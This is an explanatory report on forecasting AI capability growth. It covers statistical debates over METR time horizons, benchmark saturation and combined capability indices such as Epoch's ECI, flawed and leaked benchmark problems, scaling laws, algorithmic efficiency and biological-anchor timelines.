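METR's two-stage method fits the trend line to the AI models' estimated horizons as if they were exact. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss replaced this method with a single Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about every unknown quantity and updates them together.

The method comes from educational testing. Each task, like an exam question, has a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Each AI system has an ability, and its chance of success depends on how far that ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, plus a random component, because two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a curve over release dates, and Moss tried four such curves on data that ended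 with GPT-5.2.

| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
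| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fitting. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and the Brier scores were nearly identical. The left-out results come from the same period as the rest, so these scores are little evidence of how well each curve forecasts. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law fit allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and it gave no support to slower growth.

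The curves are hard to separate because METR has data on many task attempts but few systems. The attempts help estimate each system's ability, but each system adds only one point to the trend, and METR's newer suite had covered only 14 systems at its release. Running the same systems again adds little because repeated attempts usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

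A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves. Moss refitted all four with the older AI models included, and their scores differed by at most three points. The longer series also has a visible kink, which none of the smooth curves fits well.

Moss's claim about 80% horizons was more disputed. Suppose three equally common kinds of task take people an hour, and a system succeeds on 95% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its success rate is 80% on a typical task but only 72% on a task picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter for random tasks than for typical ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded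 that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

METR staff replied that their curve already includes the spread in difficulty, since they fit it to every attempt at every task. Moss conceded that he had wrongly described METR's figure as one for typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and, also using random tasks, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The statistician suspected that Moss's model counted errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss had treated every human time as exact because METR's public data did not include the individual timings. Two careful analyses of much the same data thus give 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten. In Moss's model, switching from typical to random tasks delays the date of reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months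 under exponential growth and by 11 months under quadratic growth.

### Reasons to expect a bend

If the data cannot settle the shape of the curve, forecasters have to argue for one on other grounds. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), mentions in passing the main argument for superexponential growth, which is that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. If a system can do anything that skilled people can do, however long it takes them, then no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, and its horizon has no finite value. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system is ever built, horizons must have outgrown any exponential along the way.

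This argument does not establish when the bend comes, and the horizon could keep doubling every four months for years first. It is also more about the unit of measurement than about ability. If a two-year project requires hardly any skill that a one-year project does not, a steady rise in ability is enough to send the horizon to infinity. Nguyen and Fithian make the related point that tasks beyond the present limit of about 30 hours may not get harder with length at the same rate. If difficulty barely rose over some range of lengths, horizons would rise sharply without any acceleration in ability, and if difficulty rose steeply, horizons would appear to plateau.

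Ability itself might accelerate if AI systems took over AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this would not necessarily make ability infinite by a finite date. If ability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*, growth is exponential, and if the rate rises more than proportionally, growth is superexponential. Ability becomes infinite on a finite date if the rate is proportional to *A*², but not if it is proportional to *A* × log *A*, although that growth eventually outruns every exponential. Reaching infinity by a finite date is even harder if the model includes the time that each round of improvement takes, because the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length. Near the border between growth that becomes infinite by a finite date and growth that doesn't, measurements would hardly show which was happening.

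*METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in time horizons will slow. It attributes much of AI companies' progress after 2024 to scaling up reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of their computing budgets. A company can quickly multiply a small budget by ten, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget. It expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still leave horizons about ten times longer than seven-month doublings would have, putting them two years ahead of the old trend.

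One commenter on the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That part of the acceleration depends on inputs continuing to rise quickly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion.

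A year or two of more measurements should separate the main possibilities. In the invented example, neighbouring curves are about a factor of two apart after one year and nearly a factor of five apart after two years. But METR's suite doesn't give reliable values beyond 16 hours, just as models reach the range where the curves diverge. Longer tasks would help only if METR also ran older models on them, because otherwise the change of tasks could cause a bend in the curve. Researchers could test Ge and colleagues' account by running each new model with its reasoning switched on and off to see which of the two abilities is flattening.

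### Where to start the trend line

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024, would be equal if growth were perfectly exponential. They differ largely because of a flat stretch in 2023. On the newer suite, METR puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November version at 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later. That is about 6.5 doublings from either version, which works out to five months each over the 32 months since March 2023, or 3.8 months each over the nearly 25 months since November. METR fits a line to all the models, not just two, but leaving out a flat stretch shortens the doubling time in the same way.

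The longest window averages over the most history, including models that companies built with quite different methods. A shorter one is more relevant to current methods but has fewer models in it. The standard error of a fitted slope shows the cost:

standard error = σ / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

Here σ is the typical error in one model's horizon, which is about half a doubling if the interval extends a factor of two either way. With seven evenly spaced models over two years, the 95% margin on the slope is about 0.6 doublings a year. With four models over one year, it rises to 1.3. A seven-month doubling time means 1.7 doublings a year and a four-month doubling time means 3, a difference of 1.3. Two years of data are therefore enough to distinguish the two rates, but one year is barely enough.

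That calculation treats the models' errors as independent, but all the models attempt the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger shash42, points out that progress in 2025 took place between one and four hours on METR's original scale, a range with only 14 tasks. A quirk in those tasks would affect every model that year. Errors in human times may also distort the growth rate. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks for 2024 models. METR suspects that the SWE-bench estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make older models look weaker and growth look faster.

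A trend break on other tests is therefore better evidence than a closer fit to METR's data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale and looked for a date when the pace of progress changed. They found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

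*TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' judgement about research experiments, gives an example of searching for a date when a trend changed. When a single line was fitted to its data, the middle models fell below the line and those at both ends fell above it, which suggests that the trend steepened. The researchers then tried every release date with at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and computed an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one. The largest value fell in December 2025. This kind of search needs a stricter cutoff than a test of one date fixed in advance, because the best of many candidate dates can have a high F-statistic by chance.

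The 2024 acceleration has good support by these standards. It appears on both METR's tasks and the combined scale, it continued in the models of 2025, and reasoning training could explain it. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests that it is not just an effect of measuring in human time. They estimated each system's ability on a scale where every step of the same size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, and after rescaling, those abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly. But two straight lines that meet at a kink fit a single acceleration as well as a smooth superexponential curve does. The doubling time would now stay constant under the first model but keep falling under the second.

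There is some evidence of a second acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though it warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with its competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), grants that the company's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. After such a jump, later models would stay a constant distance above the old trend line instead of moving further above it, as they would if progress had sped up. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the single jump.

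## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Benchmarks in mathematics, science, computer use and many other subjects help check how general AI progress has been, but few remain useful long enough to show a trend by themselves.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

A large difference in ability hardly changes a test score near its floor or ceiling. The floor is 0%, or about 25% on an exam with four options per question, because random guessing would score that much on average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

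Suppose the best system's odds of answering correctly triple every year, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If the score starts at 2%, the next six yearly scores are 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83% and 94%. Ability improves at the same rate throughout, but the scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. A forecaster who extended the rise from 36% to 62% in a straight line would predict a score of 114% two years later.

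Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a math benchmark that Epoch runs, took 14 months. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It scored 97.6% on the corrected set, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI figures that the software company Vellum reproduces. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

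The change in problems explains little of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and impossible to get right, removing them would have raised the 5% score to about 9%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, depend much more on how models are tested. People can solve all the puzzles, but the best AI model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher figure. ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models, and by that measure the benchmark had not saturated. The difference between 30% in July and 99.9%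 in September therefore combines six weeks of progress in models with a change of harness.

### Putting different tests on one scale

The researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get a longer series by joining many benchmarks. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

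score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point, and it is gentler for benchmarks whose questions vary widely in difficulty. Moss's model of METR's data has a similar form but uses results on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks have no public question-level results.

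Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The fraction is the odds of a right answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. In an invented example, test A is easy and test B is hard. Models X and Y have never taken the same test, but models P and Q have taken both A and B.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | – | 0.5 |
| P | 73% | 12% | 1.0 |
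| Q | 88% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Y | – | 73% | 2.5 |

Someone first has to fix the scale, for instance by giving test A a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The log-odds of P and Q on test A are then their capabilities, 1 and 2. On test B, their log-odds are −2 and 0. One unit of capability adds two units of log-odds on B, so its slope is 2. Q scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals Q's capability, 2. Model X's 62% on A corresponds to a capability of 0.5, and model Y's 73% on B corresponds to 2 + 1/2, or 2.5. The formula predicts that Y would get 92% on A and X only 5% on B, even though their raw scores of 62% and 73% look similar.

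Without P and Q, there would be no way to tell how hard test B is compared with A. The real data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and exclude models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests, where nearly every model scores close to zero. The researchers put the hardest benchmarks far beyond the best models of late 2025, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty. One of those benchmarks, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, saturated within a year.

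The capability of the leading models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the method uses no release dates. The gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65) is about one year's rise at that rate.

To make the units easier to interpret, the researchers matched capabilities to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with both measures and tested it on the rest. In that test, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. By their formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles every four months, though the paper's main text says five.

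Extending the line by three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion to weeks is rough, since a capability of 4.4 corresponds to about 1,900 hours by the same formula, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of full-time work.

The researchers call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress if they had used it in September 2024, just before reasoning models spread.

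### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points, and a rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

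The table shows some of the models that held the record, with Epoch AI's estimates as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
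| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after the cutoff for this table, at 167.

A small gap between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is more capable. In June ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had "dethroned" GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, a lead far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Past scores also change when Epoch adds results, because it estimates all models and benchmarks together. In Epoch's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026 Gemini 3 Pro was slightly behind, although neither model had changed.

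Epoch has tested for a speed-up in several ways. In one analysis, it took the 17 models that set a new high on the index between December 2021 and December 2025, and compared how well a single straight line fit their scores with how well two lines did, meeting at the best-fitting date, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise extra parameters and are better when lower. Two lines scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for one line. When Epoch resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, two lines scored lower in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch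 did not try a curve that accelerates smoothly.

Searches of this kind also find accelerations that never happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated steady progress, and the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. It detected real accelerations within two or three months under realistic conditions, so the paper suggests using it to flag possible changes for further study.

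Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, scored their predictions for the next six months, then repeated this with later dates. It did this for the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine learning problems). On the first three measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

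WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. It also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not emphasised in recent training. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, so the 2024 acceleration may be partly specific to work that a program can check.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record ECI score had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for older ones. The line for reasoning models also began nearly five points higher in September 2024, equal to about four months of progress at the new pace. The 13 models that have set records since then fall close to a straight line. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at a constant rate, at least on the ECI scale.

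Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and the 90% prediction interval for a new record on that date is 166 to 176. Anthropic has its own version of the index, built mostly from internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

### What a straight line on the index means

The scale of the index is partly a convention. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would not change the scores the formula predicts, and neither would adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Researchers therefore have to anchor the scale to a benchmark or a pair of models. The choice of anchor shifts or stretches the scale, but a linear trend remains linear.

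The choice of a logistic curve has a larger effect. If we measured capability as Z = e^C and rewrote the formula to match, every predicted score would stay the same. But *C* rises linearly by 0.55 a year, while Z grows exponentially, multiplying by 1.73 a year. No test result could show which of the two measures the real amount of ability. The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ for this reason, since a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

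A straight line on the index means that the odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor over equal periods. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the odds by 1.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 3 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. Tripling the odds raises a score of 50% to 75%.

Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, so linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are two measures of the same progress.

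Epoch also treats changes in slope as meaningful, even though the slope itself is not. This is safest for sudden changes. If the slope doubles on a particular day, it still doubles that day under any smooth rescaling, including the change from *C* to Z. But a gradual acceleration can appear or disappear depending on the unit. The 2024 break therefore depends less on Epoch's scale than the claim that progress has been linear since then does.

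### Faulty questions, tuning and selective scores

Combining benchmarks does not remove their errors. SWE-bench Verified, which contributes to the index, consists of 500 real software problems, and a program checks each fix by running test cases. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. A system that fixed everything properly could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

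Bad test cases and leaked problems distort scores in opposite directions. A bad test case lowers scores, and if it affects all models equally, it mainly lowers the maximum achievable score. Leaked problems raise the scores of models that trained on them, usually the newer ones, so progress looks faster than it is. A leak can also help a model pass a bad test case, because the model can learn from it which particular solution will pass.

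One way to check whether test material leaked into a model's training data is to rebuild the test with new material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, says that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Memorised vulnerabilities could explain much of the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder.

Companies can also train for particular tests or types of task. Averaging over benchmarks helps offset this when companies specialise in different things. For example, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, some Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places in images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. But it does not help when all companies train heavily for mathematics and coding and the benchmarks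 being averaged mostly test those skills. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make these models seem closer to the leaders than they are.

A company can also publish only its good results. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. But only five of the benchmarks in the original paper were Epoch's own evaluations. When a model had several scores from different test settings, the researchers used the highest, which favors models that many people have tested. Splitting a benchmark into two would also double its weight.

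The hardest objection to answer is that high scores may not translate into useful work. The close match with METR's horizons does not resolve this objection, because the horizons are also measured on test tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from freelance work. The second-best model on both tests scored 67.7% and 21.3%. A lead of less than seven points on the exam therefore accompanied almost twice the score on freelance work. Exam results can understate large gains in useful work as well as overstate small ones, so a forecast about jobs or research needs results from tests closer to that work.

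### The August 2026 audit of progress evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, by Fabricio Costa, examines whether public records could support a forecast that connects computing power to ability, and finds three bottlenecks. Costa collected data on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026, and recorded 144 events such as releases, results and corrections. He chose the systems for this purpose, so his percentages describe only his collection.

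The first is that researchers rarely have both numbers for the same system. Costa found estimates of training computation for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. The gaps depend on what companies disclose, so forecasters cannot treat them as random.

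The data are scarce partly because Costa uses only METR's newer task suite. Epoch AI's table of results from the original suite has both numbers for 15 systems, including open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. That is still a small sample for estimating how computation affects ability, and many companies no longer disclose how much computation they use.

Changes between versions of a benchmark are the second bottleneck. For seven systems that METR measured on both of its suites, Costa found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A seven-month doubling time on the old suite could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months on the new one. Over five doublings, uncertainty in the conversion alone would make the forecast date vary by more than nine months.

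The conversion can also depend on the scale researchers use for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, corresponding gains on the two exams were almost the same size, with a ratio of 0.98. The ratio was 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. With so few systems, both comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

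The third bottleneck is dependence on a few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's newer suite of tasks, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Costa calculates that the collection is as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. The figure is this low partly because he originally selected the records for an analysis of METR's horizons. The ECI draws on many more tests.

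Costa wants forecasters to state the benchmark version, software and computing budget behind each number, how they converted between versions, and how many systems support the claimed relationship. He also wants them to decide in advance how they will test the forecast. One of his proposals for better data is a panel of open-weight models that researchers would test repeatedly. Because these models stay available after newer ones replace them, researchers could run them on both the old and new versions of a benchmark and measure how much the scale had changed.

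## Trends in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency

Costa found few public records that link a system's training computation to its abilities, yet some of the longest-range forecasts depend on that link. These forecasts start from scaling laws, which relate training computation to how well a model predicts text. Forecasters can use investment plans and construction schedules to estimate how much computation companies will have in a few years. They can then apply the scaling laws to project future models' prediction error and, with a further assumption about how error relates to abilities, what those models will be able to do.

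### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average the loss over text the model has not seen. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

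L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the level below which no model can reduce the loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed budget can calculate how best to divide it between a larger model and more text. With the best division, the part of the loss above *E* shrinks in proportion to 1/C^0.15, where *C* is the amount of computation. Using ten times as much computation removes about 30% of that part, and removing half takes about 90 times as much.

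Kaplan and colleagues' earlier fit set no minimum for the loss, and its exponent for computation was only 0.05. Under that fit, halving the total loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises how poor a return this is. But a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, so a poor return in loss does not necessarily mean a poor return in usefulness.

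Companies bet large sums on these curves. *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter, describes how they train a range of small models, fit a line on logarithmic axes and extrapolate it to decide how to build the next big one. The extrapolation predicts only loss. It doesn't show how low the loss must be before a model can find software vulnerabilities or prove theorems, so forecasters have to estimate that from past models or from an outside comparison such as the human brain.

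### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a company reach the same loss with less computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If computation grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year when efficiency grows 3×, and 30× when efficiency grows 6×.

The table shows how long a 10,000-fold increase would take. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 10,000 times as much raw computation as GPT-2's. The last row assumes that spending has levelled off and computation grows only because chips get cheaper.

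| Computation, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.4 years |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 2.7 years |
| 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 6.4 years |

Doubling the efficiency estimate brings the projected date forward by about eight months, while an end to spending growth delays it by three years. But the last row assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on computation. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, and some algorithms help only in large training runs, so slower growth in computation would probably slow efficiency gains as well.

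### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (OpenAI, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012, with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown 1.7× a year.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard datasets. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, to separate gains due to model size and data from all other gains. They estimated that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×), which is the usual basis for the 3× in the example above.

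Both studies measure how much the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time, but loss on text does not capture improvements that companies make after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark performance instead, and its estimate of efficiency growth was higher than those in earlier work but consistent with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency grows about 4× a year. He has access to unpublished research that academics cannot see, but he did not publish the data behind his guess.

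In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Historical estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important inventions one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and adding other inventions from the literature still left the total under a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, extrapolating to large runs brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold.

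No single efficiency figure therefore holds at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design called mixture of experts reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Someone who measures progress at the larger scale would credit the whole factor of 4 to better algorithms, although most of that gain depends on the extra computation. Davidson thinks this barely inflates AI companies' own figures, because he guesses that they compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, and training runs grow little in that time. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would confirm this.

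### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was the first full forecast built from these trends. Cotra wanted to predict when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Then she projected how fast that requirement would fall as algorithms improved, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much a company would be willing to spend. The forecast date is when that spending would buy enough computation to train the system.

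The hardest quantity to estimate is the computation needed to train transformative AI, and the report bases this estimate on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in about a billion seconds, so the lowest anchor is the roughly 10^24 operations in one upbringing. The highest is about 10^41, a guess at the computation in all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. The report gives most weight to anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as large as a brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. The result also depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback, since each training example takes more computation when feedback is slower. Averaging over the anchors gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

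Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs by studying the other. He noted that Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Defenders of the anchors reply that the evolution anchor is a soft upper bound, since a search that needed more computation than evolution would be surprisingly bad. That reply helps against someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away, but with a range of 17 powers of ten, the median still depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted.

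Later evidence casts doubt on two of the report's inputs. The report assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later measured a doubling about every eight months. This error made the forecast too late. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lowest anchor, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. That result counts against the lowest anchor, which gave the earliest dates.

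In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. She now had in mind a lower, more specific milestone, AI that could automate AI research, and thought it more likely that training with short feedback loops would be enough. Measuring growth in computing power cannot settle which milestone to use or what training it requires.

### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in leading training runs has grown 4× to 5× a year. It estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4. The computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3× or 1.4× a year, so better chips explain only part of the increase in training computation. Companies have also bought many more chips and run them for longer.

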